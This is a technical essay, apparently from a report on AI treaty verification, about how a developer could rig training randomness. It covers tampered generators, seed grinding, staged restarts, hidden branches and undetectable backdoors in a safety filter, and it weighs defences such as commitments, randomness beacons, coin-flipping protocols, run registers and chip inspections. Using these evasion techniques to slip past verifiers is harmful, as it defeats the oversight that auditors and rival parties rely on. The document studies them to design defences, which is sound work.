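For chatbots, the random numbers used in reinforcement learning may matter more, because the model can learn only from the answers it happens to write. A developer that chose these numbers could make the model practise some kinds of answer and rarely try others, without changing the scoring rule.

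#### The random number generator

A developer can also tamper with the generator so that every number it produces is slightly wrong. Dahiya and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a way of measuring how far an input can change before a model's answer does. The method adds random noise to the input many times and counts how often the answer stays the same. Their altered generator made every negative noise value positive by changing one bit in a 64-bit number, which caused the method to overstate the safe distance by up to 81 times.

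That was the worst case among 500 pictures. A subtler version, which changed only some of the negative values, overstated it by up to 18 times. Both attacks affected the testing of a finished model, not its training, but they matter here because a verifier might use smoothing as a defence. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over random noise can disable a backdoor that nobody can find, if the trigger is small compared with the noise. The verifier would need trustworthy random numbers for this averaging too.

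### What a verifier can conclude from statistical tests

Tests for randomness catch careless tampering. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a set of 15. Given a million bits each, three of them detected all the tampered generators that Dahiya and colleagues built. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for those three tests, but the subtlest attacks became detectable only above about 100,000. One tampered generator also passed a separate test of whether its noise followed a normal distribution.

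Failing a test does not prove tampering either. Python's default generator failed most of the NIST tests even though nobody had tampered with it. A verifier that rejected all numbers that failed would accuse developers who had simply used common software.

For random Fourier features, the proof rules out any efficient test as long as the lattice assumption holds, so more data and better tests would not solve the problem. A verifier therefore has to control where the random numbers come from.

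A named generator and a declared seed would defeat this attack, since the developer could no longer draw the weights from a distribution of its own design. It could still search for a seed that happens to produce the hidden pattern, but it would have practically no chance of finding one. In the main experiment by Collins and colleagues, about one honest draw in five fitted a given key closely enough, so the chance that all 1,200 features fit is below one in 10⁸⁰⁰. The chance would still be negligible if a tenth of them were allowed to miss.

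The parties must also trust the generator. Dahiya and colleagues recall that the US National Security Agency promoted a generator, Dual EC, for official standards, and that the security company RSA made it the default in one of its encryption libraries. Cryptographers had raised concerns by 2005, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency was secretly weakening encryption standards. Two states that distrust each other would probably not accept a generator that either had designed alone.

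A developer who uses a trusted generator and declares the seed can still choose among honest runs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly.

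## Setting a seed the developer cannot choose

Even with a named generator and a declared seed, the developer can try one seed after another until it likes the result. To prevent this, the agreement needs a rule that sets the seed without giving the developer any choice.

### Computing the seed from the training data

Choi and colleagues make the seed depend on the training data. They use a cryptographic hash function H, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can practically find two files with the same fingerprint, or predict how the fingerprint will change when the file does. For a dataset with the examples d₁ to dₐ, the seed is

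s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

where ∘ joins the pieces end to end and s_rand is the 32-bit number that the developer may choose. Two fixed, public generators then turn s into the initial weights and the data order. The verifier can repeat the calculation, for which it needs only the fingerprints of the examples.

This stops the developer from using an order they composed themselves. An epoch of 1,000 batches has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, so the chance that any of the 4.3 billion values of s_rand produces a particular one is about one in 10²⁵⁵⁸. Choi and colleagues treat the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are unrelated random values, though they concede that no real function fully meets this ideal. Under this assumption, the developer has no better way to find a favourable order than to guess and check.

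The formula also blocks an attack in which the developer designs training examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. To design such an example, the developer has to know what the weights will be when training reaches it. But changing a single bit of the example changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the entire data order.

But the developer may not need one exact order. Suppose it wants the filter's 100 harmless questions about power stations to fall in the last ten of an epoch's 100 batches. A fair shuffle puts all of them there about once in 10¹⁰² cases, so no search will find such a seed. But the best of 4.3 billion shuffles would put about 33 of them there, against ten in an average shuffle. The developer could find that shuffle without any training, by computing each one and counting. At a tenth of a millisecond per shuffle, a single processor core could try all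 4.3 billion in five days. Nobody has tested whether such a modest imbalance would change the filter noticeably.

### Why the developer can still choose

The developer chooses s_rand, so it can train 100 filters, each with a different value, and release the one it prefers, because all of them will pass the check.

Removing s_rand from the formula would not solve the problem, because any change to the data also gives a new seed. If the developer can choose whether to end each of the 10,000 requests with a space, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions of the dataset that are practically equivalent for training but have unrelated seeds. Seed grinding means trying permitted inputs until one gives a convenient seed.

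An agreement that fixes the exact dataset would stop these edits after the signing. But whoever makes the last edit before the signing can compute the seeds for many versions of the dataset and propose the version with the best seed. Developers also probably won't share their pretraining data with a rival, so they could keep editing that part themselves.

### Committing first and drawing later

Grinding works because the developer can compute the seed while it can still change the inputs. The parties can prevent it by adding a value that nobody knows until the inputs are fixed. This value can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable values at fixed times. NIST's beacon issues 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025).

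For the safety filter, the procedure could look like this:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint C of the data, the code, the settings and the method for deriving seeds, and publishes it with a time stamp. This is its commitment. With some random padding, C reveals nothing about the data, but the developer cannot later present different data that match it.
2. The parties wait until a time that the agreement names, such as noon on the following day.
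3. The beacon issues the value R for that minute.
4. Both parties compute the seed s = H(C ∥ R), where ∥ joins the two values.
5. The agreed program derives all further seeds from s, for example H(s ∥ "weights") for the initial weights and H(s ∥ "epoch 1") for the first shuffle.

If the developer could see R before publishing C, it could grind the data as before. If it could choose which minute's output to use from the NIST beacon, it would have 1,440 seeds a day to pick from. And if C did not cover the code, the developer could pick a shuffling program after learning R.

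Including C in the last hash gives two developers different seeds even if they use the same beacon value. The commitment should also cover the developer's identity. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports other researchers' finding that someone could otherwise pass off another party's trained model as their own.

This is an established practice outside AI. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) lists several examples. One is RFC 3797, a procedure for choosing committee members at random, which fixes and publishes the pool of candidates before the random inputs exist. Election auditors likewise fix the list of ballots before drawing the sample they will check by hand. For audits in general, the NIST beacon project describes the formula Hash(S ∥ R), where S is a statement the auditor publishes in advance and R is a later beacon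 value.

Researchers have also proposed using public randomness for training. In the protocol of *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to its data and then takes the data order from a public source of time-stamped random bits. It also publishes a cryptographic proof that it carried out the updates correctly, which the verifier can check without seeing the data or the weights. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes a system that pays participants for training models. The system derives the seed for the batches from the latest block of a blockchain, a public ledger that grows one block at a time. Participants cannot claim the reward with a model they have already trained, because they must train with a seed that did not exist at the time.

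A developer could commit to a long program containing a table of numbers that steers the training, and a fingerprint of the program would not reveal the table. *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore requires both a commitment to the training procedure and a limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. The information that shapes the model then has to come from the data. No general method can calculate this shortest length, but the parties could read the actual code and limit its length.

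If the developer commits once and the seed is drawn once, an outcome that occurs in 1% of honest runs has a 1% chance of occurring. The parties also have to count attempts, because the developer could otherwise register ten commitments and use the one with the best seed, or abandon a run and draw again. This rule does not remove the differences that rounding causes between two pretraining runs with the same seed.

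### Three ways to supply the random numbers

None of the three remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requires a public beacon.

| Remedy | Who could still influence the result |
|---|---|
| The verifier supplies the random numbers | The verifier |
| The developer proves that it drew them properly | The developer, if the proof does not rule out earlier draws |
| Several servers generate them jointly | A server that quits when it dislikes the result |

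The first remedy suits a bank that hires a company to train its model. Between rivals, it gives the verifier the power the developer had before. A verifier that knows the recipe could train many models in private and hand over a seed that produces an unusually weak or exploitable one. If it supplied the initial weights instead of a seed, it could even plant the backdoor itself in the type of model the proof covers. Other countries would also have to take the verifier's word that the numbers were random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* makes this objection to audits in which the auditor uses its own randomness, because third parties cannot re-check the selection.

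For the second remedy, the developer has to prove that its seed is tied to one event it could not repeat, such as a particular beacon value. Proving that its numbers came from the right distribution is not enough, because that would also be true of a seed it picked from twenty honest draws. Goldwasser and colleagues say that such a proof would take the developer considerably more work than the training itself. The developer does not need this proof for the seed if it can show the verifier the seed and the fingerprints of its data, because the verifier can then compute the hash itself.

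The third remedy is the most promising for parties that distrust each other. It works as long as at least one server is honest, but it may not work if a server quits.

### Two states without a common beacon

After the Dual EC affair, another state might reject a beacon run by an American agency. The two states could combine the outputs of one beacon from each side using XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* notes that the XOR of several sources is random as long as one of them is.

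But this is safe only if each state fixes its value before seeing the other's. Suppose the first state publishes a. If the second state wants the seed to be t, it can publish a XOR t as its supposedly random value, and the combination will be t.

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to flip a coin for their car. A simple modern version for the developer and the verifier has four steps:

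1. The developer draws a long random number a and sends its fingerprint H(a).
2. The verifier draws a random number b and sends it.
3. The developer reveals a, and the verifier checks it against the fingerprint.
4. Both compute a XOR b and use it in place of the beacon value.

The developer cannot change a after seeing b, and the verifier does not know a when it sends b, so the result is random if at least one of them draws its number at random. Blum designed his protocol for the same purpose, to force a party to use a random number even when another would serve it better. He based it on the difficulty of factoring 160-digit numbers, and had each number expire after five years in case somebody factored it.

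In his version, only one party learns the result at first, and she can prove it to the other later. This could appeal to a developer that does not want a rival to know its initial weights. The developer could train with a XOR b and reveal a only when the verifier inspects the model. But it would then know how the model turned out before deciding whether to reveal a.

#### The power to quit

Even if the developer has to reveal *a* immediately, it learns the result first, when *b* arrives. If it dislikes the result, it can blame a broken connection and ask to start again. One permitted redraw raises its chance of getting the outcome it wants from 50% to 75%, and three raise it to 94%. If the chance starts at 1%, one redraw raises it to about 2%.

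In a footnote, Blum describes a party that quits because it does not like the result. His solution is a judge who looks at the signed messages and makes the parties finish the protocol. Two rival states probably have no judge whom both would obey.

How much the developer gains by quitting depends on what it can find out before it has to reveal a. It can compute a shuffle almost instantly, so it can always reject an order it dislikes. But it has to train the filter to learn how the filter would treat questions about power stations, so a deadline of a few seconds would prevent most selection based on the finished model's behaviour. Even Picard's small image classifier took 30 seconds to train.

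The parties can also agree to penalize quitting. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev distinguish two standards of fairness. The weaker one, which Blum's protocol meets, lets an honest party stop without a result if the other party quits, while the stronger one requires that the honest party still end up with a random bit.

The weaker standard may be enough for a training agreement, because the developer wants to train and needs a seed. If it quits, it gets neither a seed nor permission to train. The verifier sends b before it knows the result, so it cannot wait to see the result and quit if the result is bad for it. It could still delay a rival by refusing to take part at all, so the agreement would need a separate rule for that.

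#### Cleve's bound

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no exchange of messages between two parties can fully meet the stronger standard. As Moran and colleagues state the result, a party in a protocol with r rounds can always shift the other's coin by at least 1/(8r + 2). This minimum is 10 percentage points for one round, 1.2 for ten and about 0.12 for 100.

The proof gives each party a fallback bit at every stage, the result it would announce if the other party quit then. Before any messages, the two fallback bits are independent, so in a fair protocol they agree only half the time, but at the end they always agree. At some point in between, one party's fallback bit must therefore predict the final result better than the other's does. A cheating party can follow the protocol until then and quit if it dislikes its own fallback bit, leaving the other party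 with a bit that reflects less of the exchange. Cleve writes down 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them achieves that much.

Repeating Blum's protocol many times and taking the majority result reduces the bias, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Moran and colleagues found an r-round protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant. The parties exchange bits in every round, but the bits are dummies until a hidden, randomly chosen round, which is the first to contain the real result. A party that quits because it dislikes a bit usually does not know whether that bit was real.

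A third country could help, because completely fair protocols exist when most of the parties are honest and every party can send messages to all the others at once. With three states, this means no two may collude. Cleve showed that the problem returns when half of the parties are dishonest, and *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit for any number of corrupted parties. For their third remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues require only that not all the servers are dishonest. This condition is too weak to rule out every bias, because a single honest server makes the numbers unpredictable but the dishonest ones can still quit after seeing them.

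#### Delay functions and shared beacons

A party gains by quitting only if it knows the result before it must decide whether to quit. A delay function can keep it from knowing that early. This is a calculation that takes a set time, such as an hour, however many processors work on it, because each step needs the result of the one before. For some delay functions, whoever does the calculation can produce a short proof that the result is correct, which others can check quickly.

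The developer and the verifier could agree to exchange a and b within ten minutes and then feed a XOR b into a one-hour delay function, whose output becomes the random value. The developer could not know that value until long after it had to reveal a. It could still quit, but it would have to do so without knowing the value, so a redraw would not favour it. Cleve's bound does not apply here because the cheating party in his proof can compute its fallback bit before deciding whether to quit.

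This depends on how fast the best available hardware is. A state with chips ten times as fast as the parties assumed would finish the calculation in six minutes, before the ten-minute window closed. The parties would therefore need a delay much longer than the window.

A beacon that several organisations run together may be more practical. In drand, one such public beacon, each member holds a share of a secret key, and a minimum number of members must cooperate to produce each value. A smaller group cannot predict or change the value, and anyone can check it with a public key. If too many members refuse to cooperate, the beacon stops, but the next value does not change. Two states could set up such a network with members from both sides and from neutral countries. Each state would have to believe that the other could not recruit enough members to reach the minimum.

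### Grinding through the choice of procedure

A rule for generating seeds can look natural even though somebody chose it for its result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with elliptic curves, the equations behind much of today's encryption. A curve has a few large constants, and some constants might make the encryption weak in a way that only whoever wrote the standard knows about. To reassure users, several standards bodies published a seed for each curve and computed a constant by hashing the seed.

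Some of these standards call such curves "verifiably random". The researchers, who call themselves the BADA55 Research Team, point out on their website that users can verify only the hash calculation. A curve would pass the same check even if its author had not chosen the seed at random.

To show how easily an author could exploit this, Bernstein and colleagues searched for seeds whose constant started with BADA55EC, a harmless pattern they used in place of a secret weakness. Only one in 4.3 billion hashes has this pattern, and the curves also had to pass all the usual security tests. They found one such curve within seven hours, using 41 graphics cards that each computed 170 million hashes a second.

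Other standard-setters had already tried to remove this freedom. The German Brainpool group derived its seeds from the digits of π and e, assuming that nobody can manipulate mathematical constants. But whoever writes a standard still chooses the constant, the hash function, the seed length, how to read off the digits and how to move to the next seed after a failure. By combining such choices, Bernstein and colleagues identified millions of natural-sounding procedures and ran about a million of them in a few hours. They wanted a constant that contained the string BADA55, which happens in about one case in 136,000, so they could expect around eight successes.

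The BADA55 Research Team published one of the successful procedures, which started from cos(1), and gave plausible reasons for each choice. The team recounts that a critic called cos(1) arbitrary and objected that π and e are much more prominent constants. The team then produced a second curve from e, and it also contained BADA55. In the team's experience, people who see a single procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others the author could have used.

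The study measures how difficult an attack would be and does not claim that anyone manipulated a real standard. It found that the Brainpool procedure, as published, does not generate any of the Brainpool curves below 512 bits, although a procedure in a later document does. Bernstein and colleagues found no earlier mention of the mismatch, which suggests that users may never have tried the verification that was supposed to reassure them.

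The drafters of a rule for training seeds have to make similar choices, including the hash function, the generator, the shuffling method, the order in which the program joins the fingerprints, and the beacon. Twenty choices with two reasonable options each give about a million procedures. If the seed came from public data that already existed, such as the treaty text or yesterday's beacon value, the drafters could try them all. The parties therefore have to commit to the method for deriving seeds before the beacon issues its value, so that the drafters cannot tell which procedure will give a good seed.

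Grinding for a trained behaviour takes much more computation than grinding for a curve. The 41 graphics cards computed about seven billion hashes a second, but a developer must train a filter to find out how it behaves. However, a drafter could test a million procedures in minutes to find one that gives a convenient data order.

### Recipes that work with most seeds

A randomly drawn seed makes the released model a fair sample of what the recipe produces, but it doesn't make the recipe harmless. A developer could experiment in private before it proposes or commits to a recipe, find a data mixture that produces the weakness it wants in 90% of runs, and then accept whatever seed is drawn.

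In Chang, Kuo and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, the dataset accounted for 49% of the variance, which suggests how much a developer could gain by choosing its data. If it measured the average result for each of 25 such datasets and committed to the one it liked best, it could expect to gain about 1.4 standard deviations of the overall spread (√0.49 × 1.97). With the dataset fixed, choosing the best of ten seeds would gain only about 1.1. The interval for the dataset's share is wide, so the gain of 1.4 could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.6.

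Goldwasser and colleagues make the same distinction. Their remedies work when the company training the model supplies only computing power for a standard procedure. They consider the problem considerably harder when the company also contributes its expertise, and they leave that case to future work. A frontier developer that writes its own recipe and submits it for approval falls under the harder case.

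Choi and colleagues argue informally that, when initial weights are drawn at random, a developer would have to try an impractical number of seeds to reach a particular set of final weights. The units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing the network's outputs, so a layer with b units has b! equivalent arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them. This makes it hard to forge a training record that ends in a given model. It doesn't make it harder to find a seed that produces a certain behaviour, because all the arrangements behave identically and the developer would accept any of them.

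Choi and colleagues add that for a linear model, the argument fails even for the weights, because training leads to about the same result from every starting point. A developer can therefore adjust the data to get the model it wants whatever the seed. In deep networks, a developer might try to construct examples that push the weights in a chosen direction at almost any point in training. Choi and colleagues mention this possibility but knew of no way to do it.

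Before approving the recipe, the verifier could look for common weaknesses by training a few filters with its own seeds and studying them for as long as it liked. A weakness that appears in 90% of runs would probably appear in these too, but the verifier would still have to test the right topic to find it. For a frontier model, the verifier might be able to afford only smaller versions, which may behave differently. A weakness that depends on a rare seed would probably not appear in any of these trial runs.

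### Seeds for reinforcement learning

The formula based on the dataset does not work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash answers that the model has not yet written.

Drawing the seed after the developer commits avoids part of the problem, because the developer can commit to the program that will produce the data. It would publish fingerprints of the starting weights, the list of prompts, the scoring program and the settings, and then receive the seed s. A chatbot writes an answer one token at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and a random number determines which one it writes. If the agreement requires these random numbers to be derived from s, for example as H(s ∥ update ∥ prompt ∥ position), then the commitment and the seed determine the answers, although nobody knows them beforehand.

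In practice, rounding can change which token a random number selects. This happens when the number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, where a tiny difference in the computed probabilities changes the choice. If rounding moved these boundaries by one part in 100,000, roughly five of the 500,000 tokens sampled for an update would differ in a second run. Each of them could change the rest of its answer, and later updates would then start from different weights. A verifier would find it hard to tell whether rounding had produced those tokens or the developer had chosen them.

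Some of the data may also come from outside the program, such as people's scores for the answers or results from live web searches. A developer that already knows all the later random numbers could run the next hundred updates with several versions of the human scores and report the version that works best.

Drawing fresh seeds during training would make such planning harder. After each step or group of steps, the developer would publish a fingerprint of the current weights and of any new outside data. The next beacon value would then set the random numbers for the next step or group. The developer could still estimate how a false score would affect training on average, but could no longer check the effect against the actual draws.

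Choi and colleagues propose a similar method for developers that receive their data in instalments and train on each one before seeing the next. Each instalment gets its own seed, computed from its data and s_rand. They require every instalment to be large enough that nobody can find a desired order by brute force. The developer can still edit an example to get another seed, so their method has the same weakness as the original formula.

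| Source of the seed for each step | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One draw at the start, combined with the step number | A restart gets the same random numbers again | The developer knows all future random numbers |
| The data of each instalment | No beacon needed | One edited example gives a new seed |
| A new beacon value after each commitment | The developer cannot see ahead | Slow, and a restart may bring a new draw |

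If a beacon issues one value a minute, 1,000 updates with a fresh seed each would take more than 16 hours. Changing the seed every 100 updates would require only ten values. Restarts are a more serious weakness. If training crashes and the developer resumes from the last checkpoint with a new beacon value, it gets another seed, so it could stage a crash whenever it disliked the previous one. The agreement could prevent this by fixing one beacon value for each group of updates and requiring the developer to reuse it after any restart.

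Combining the initial draw with fresh beacon values may work best. The initial draw could set everything that the committed program controls, such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers. After the developer has committed to the answers, fresh beacon values could decide which ones go to human raters and which rater scores each one. The developer would still influence the result through its instructions to the raters, unless the recipe fixes those as well.

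## Counting runs, restarts and branches

Even when a beacon supplies every seed, the developer can still choose among seeds if it is allowed to abandon a run and draw again. For example, it could choose among twenty properly executed runs by claiming that nineteen had disk failures.

The parties have to limit the number of attempts, so they first have to decide what counts as one. A developer can get a second chance at several points.

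| Event | What the developer could choose |
|---|---|
| New full run | Whether to keep the result or draw again |
| Restart from the latest checkpoint | When the fault happens, and which continuation survives |
| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | How far to go back, and which data to skip |
| Branch from a checkpoint | Which of several continuations to release |
| Release | Which saved checkpoint to publish, or which ones to average |

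### Interruptions in ordinary training

The parties cannot simply forbid all this, because large runs break down often. The chips work in step, so one failed chip can stop the whole job. *OPT* (2022), Meta's report on a language model with 175 billion weights, reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The team also changed settings during the run when the loss diverged, and published its logbook. For a later Meta model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and about 78% of the unplanned ones had confirmed or suspected hardware causes.

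Training itself can also cause interruptions, such as loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss from which the model may or may not recover. Google's PaLM had roughly twenty according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), and dozens according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). The engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. When they later trained on the skipped batches, no spike appeared, so the data alone had not caused it.

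The most detailed recent record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models. The largest has 375 billion weights and was pretrained for 450,000 updates, with a checkpoint saved about every 250 updates. The team rolled it back 40 times, by up to 4,217 updates, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. In the first of two phases, 69% of the spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback resolved the problem.

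Outsiders can count these events because the team published the logs of 58 runs. The finished model alone would not reveal them.

The choice of checkpoint matters too. During a later stage of training, the score of the K2 Team's model with 3.7 billion weights fell about 28 points on a test of general knowledge at one checkpoint and had recovered by the next one tested, though the model's loss showed nothing unusual. Some teams routinely choose a checkpoint by its test results. For the fine-tuned versions of an open multilingual model, *BLOOM* (2022) reports choosing the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of data.

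### What a developer could gain from restarts

Restarts look harmless because each one affects only a small part of the run, but the gains can add up. Suppose a run consists of 40 equal segments, each of which contributes independently and equally to the variance of some hidden behaviour. The standard deviation of one segment's contribution is then σ/√40, where σ is the standard deviation between full runs. The developer trains every segment twice, blames a fault, and continues from whichever result it prefers. The better of two draws lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the total gain is

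40 × 0.56 × σ/√40 ≈ 3.6σ

This takes the compute of two full runs. Choosing the better of two finished runs would gain only 0.56σ, and choosing the best of 1,000 would gain only 3.24σ.

The real gain would be smaller, because the developer has to recognise the better segment as soon as it ends, and later training may erase the difference. But an agreement that counted full runs and not restarts would still allow developers to select among restarts, which may take less compute than selecting among full runs.

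### Registering every run

The developer must enter its commitment in a public register before each draw of a seed, and the entry stays there whatever happens to the run. The verifier accepts only models that belong to an entry.

An evasive developer could have nineteen subsidiaries register one run each. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses a similar loophole in measuring the compute used for a model by counting legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. That definition would still not cover informal partners.

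The developer could also pass off a branch as a new run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI chips, considers a developer that reports one long run as many short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended. He suggests starting every run from weights that a known generator computes from a short seed. Safety training cannot start that way because it needs a trained model, so its register entry must contain the fingerprint of the starting checkpoint instead. The entries then form a family tree in which the verifier can count the declared branches from each checkpoint.

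If the agreement also requires the developer to release the first registered run it completes, the developer can still stop every run it dislikes shortly before the end. If it wants a result that occurs in one run out of ten and can recognise it halfway through, it needs an average of nine half-runs and one complete run, which together use the compute of 5.5 full runs. The obligation therefore has to begin when the first run starts. The developer must then finish that run, release nothing, or use up a redraw that the agreement permits.

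### Restarts and skipped data

After a fault, the developer should resume from the last checkpoint with the same seed and the same data. The recipe must specify how often the program saves checkpoints, and the developer should publish a fingerprint of each one immediately. Otherwise, the developer could train several continuations and present its favourite as the original. If the developer claims to have lost the latest checkpoint, the verifier should count that as a rollback.

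Following this rule strictly could have left the largest *K2-Horizon* model stuck. The run resumed repeatedly from update 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached update 199,538 spiked there again. The pattern ended only when the run went back to update 196,000.

A formula could decide such cases instead of the developer. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten updates in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the K2 Team's monitor already resumes training automatically from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. An engineer then decides whether to go back further. An agreement could replace the engineer's decision with a schedule, such as going back 1,000 updates after three failures at the same place and 2,000 after three more. The loss thresholds would have to depend on the model's recent losses, because fixed values suit only one run.

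Under this rule the developer would struggle to fake a loss spike, because the declared weights and data determine the loss. It could still stage a hardware fault by pulling out a cable. The new continuation would differ from the old one only through rounding, which matters mainly in long runs.

An agreement needs a separate rule for skipping data, because a developer allowed to skip 200 to 500 batches could drop a stretch that happens to contain many refusals. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the makers of the Ling models skip the affected update and return its data to later batches at random, so that no data is lost. An agreement could adopt this method if the seed determines where the data return.

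The agreed recipe could perhaps ban skipping batches altogether. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping high-loss batches only delayed the instability. But the PaLM engineers relied on skipping to train a very large model, and a ban might leave a run of that size stuck.

### Redraws, lots and averages

A developer that draws an unstable seed might reasonably ask for another. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* compares two small runs that differed only in their seeds, and only one had a loss spike.

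If the agreement permits two redraws, the developer can train three runs and keep the best, which gains 0.85 standard deviations on average. The parties can reduce this gain by making every abandonment final, so the developer must decide whether to keep each run before starting the next. Its best strategy is then to keep the first run if it is more than 0.40 standard deviations above the mean, and otherwise to keep the second if it is above the mean. This strategy gains 0.63 standard deviations on average.

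A cap on rollbacks is harder to set. Four of the K2-Horizon models shared a recipe and training data, and the team rolled them back 1, 5, 13 and 43 times. A cap of ten would have stopped two of them. Full redraws seem much less necessary, because all four models finished pretraining despite the rollbacks. The parties could therefore permit very few new seeds and let the formula govern rollbacks.

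#### Choosing the released run by lot

The developer might still want several finished runs in case some fail. It could then register ten safety-training branches, train all of them, publish their fingerprints and use a later beacon value to choose which one to release. If each branch takes 1% of the compute used for pretraining, the nine extra branches add 9%.

A single run with a randomly drawn seed would be just as random as choosing one of ten branches by lot. But with ten branches, the other nine show the verifier how honest runs of this recipe behave, so the verifier does not have to repeat the recipe to find out.

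The developer would try to influence the lot by removing branches from it. If it declares the five branches it likes least failed, the lot falls on one of the other five, which average 0.74 standard deviations above the mean. A failed branch should therefore stay in the draw, and if it is chosen, the developer should have to train it again with the same seed. Refusing to release the chosen branch should count as a redraw.

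#### Averaging several runs

The parties could also average the weights from several runs and release the result. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this with its smallest OLMo 2 model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how Ai2 pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion in three separate runs with the seeds 42, 666 and 42069. The runs used the same data in different orders. Ai2 then averaged their weights to produce the final model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

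If averaging the weights of three runs roughly averages their behaviour, which nobody can guarantee, the standard deviation between the averaged models is 1/√3, or 0.58, of that between single runs. A developer that secretly made ten averaged models and released the best would then gain 0.89 single-run standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten single runs, and would need three times as many runs.

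Averaging the weights of several runs requires a common starting checkpoint. Runs with different initial weights may develop equivalent units in different places, in which case averaging would mix unrelated units. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of chance in the final stage of training but not in the pretraining run.

The parties must also fix in advance which runs enter the average and how much weight each gets. They should draw the seeds publicly, because seeds such as 42, 666 and 42069 are clearly not random draws. For averages within one run, they must fix the number and spacing of the checkpoints. The K2 Team averaged the last four checkpoints of its largest model, 1,500 updates apart, and the last six of two others, 5,000 updates apart.

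### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has tried a register on a large scale. Researchers testing a drug measure many outcomes, and some will look favourable by chance, so they must register the main outcome in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that an American government institute had funded to test heart drugs and dietary supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered, and only 2 found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease, which, without registration, their researchers might have presented as the main result.

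Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. The sample is small, and other things changed around 2000, including the quality of ordinary care and the institute's involvement in its trials. They also counted trials as registered if the entry was made before publication, even if the trial had already begun. In their table, 12 of the 25 registered trials had begun by 1996, before the 1997 law that created the registry. Training runs would need a stricter rule that requires registration before the seed is drawn, because a later entry would prove nothing.

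Studies in other fields found no such drop. Registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug about as often as unregistered ones, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found no lower share of positive results among preregistered studies.

The comparison with training also fails in two ways. Researchers who register a trial name the outcome that counts, so readers notice if they report another. A developer that wants its filter to let through questions about power stations will not name that outcome, and the register can only limit how many draws the developer gets. Training runs are also easier to repeat in secret than large trials, because they need only chips and electricity rather than hundreds of patients and their doctors.

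### How much training could stay hidden

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation somebody has used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total compute use is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job. The same reasoning limits the number of hidden runs. If a verifier knows how much computation the developer's chips can do in a year, it can work out what fraction U of that capacity is unaccounted for. If each run takes a fraction c of the year's capacity, the developer can have hidden at most U/c runs.

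Shavit proposes to check the accounts by inspecting chips. Each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer must provide a training record that explains every snapshot they find. Governments also track chip sales, so that the developer cannot keep a secret stock. For a run that lasts a year, the inspectors need about

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

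inspections a year to catch it with probability p. Here q is the chance that a randomly picked chip carries a snapshot from the run.

#### A visible run and an invisible branch

Shavit projects that pretraining a model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips could spread this run over a year using about 4,030 of them, or 4%. If each chip in the run saves a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors look at the last 30 days, 95% of those chips will have a snapshot from that period. The chance q that inspecting a randomly chosen chip reveals the run is therefore 0.038, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching it.

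Now suppose the developer trains a hidden safety branch that uses 1% as much compute. Spread over a year, the branch occupies 40 chips, q falls to 0.00038, and the same 60 inspections have a 2.3% chance of finding it. A 90% chance would require about 6,000 inspections. The developer could train ten hidden branches and still have a 79% chance that nobody finds any of them. Without a rule for the seed, it could then release the best of eleven branches, counting the declared one.

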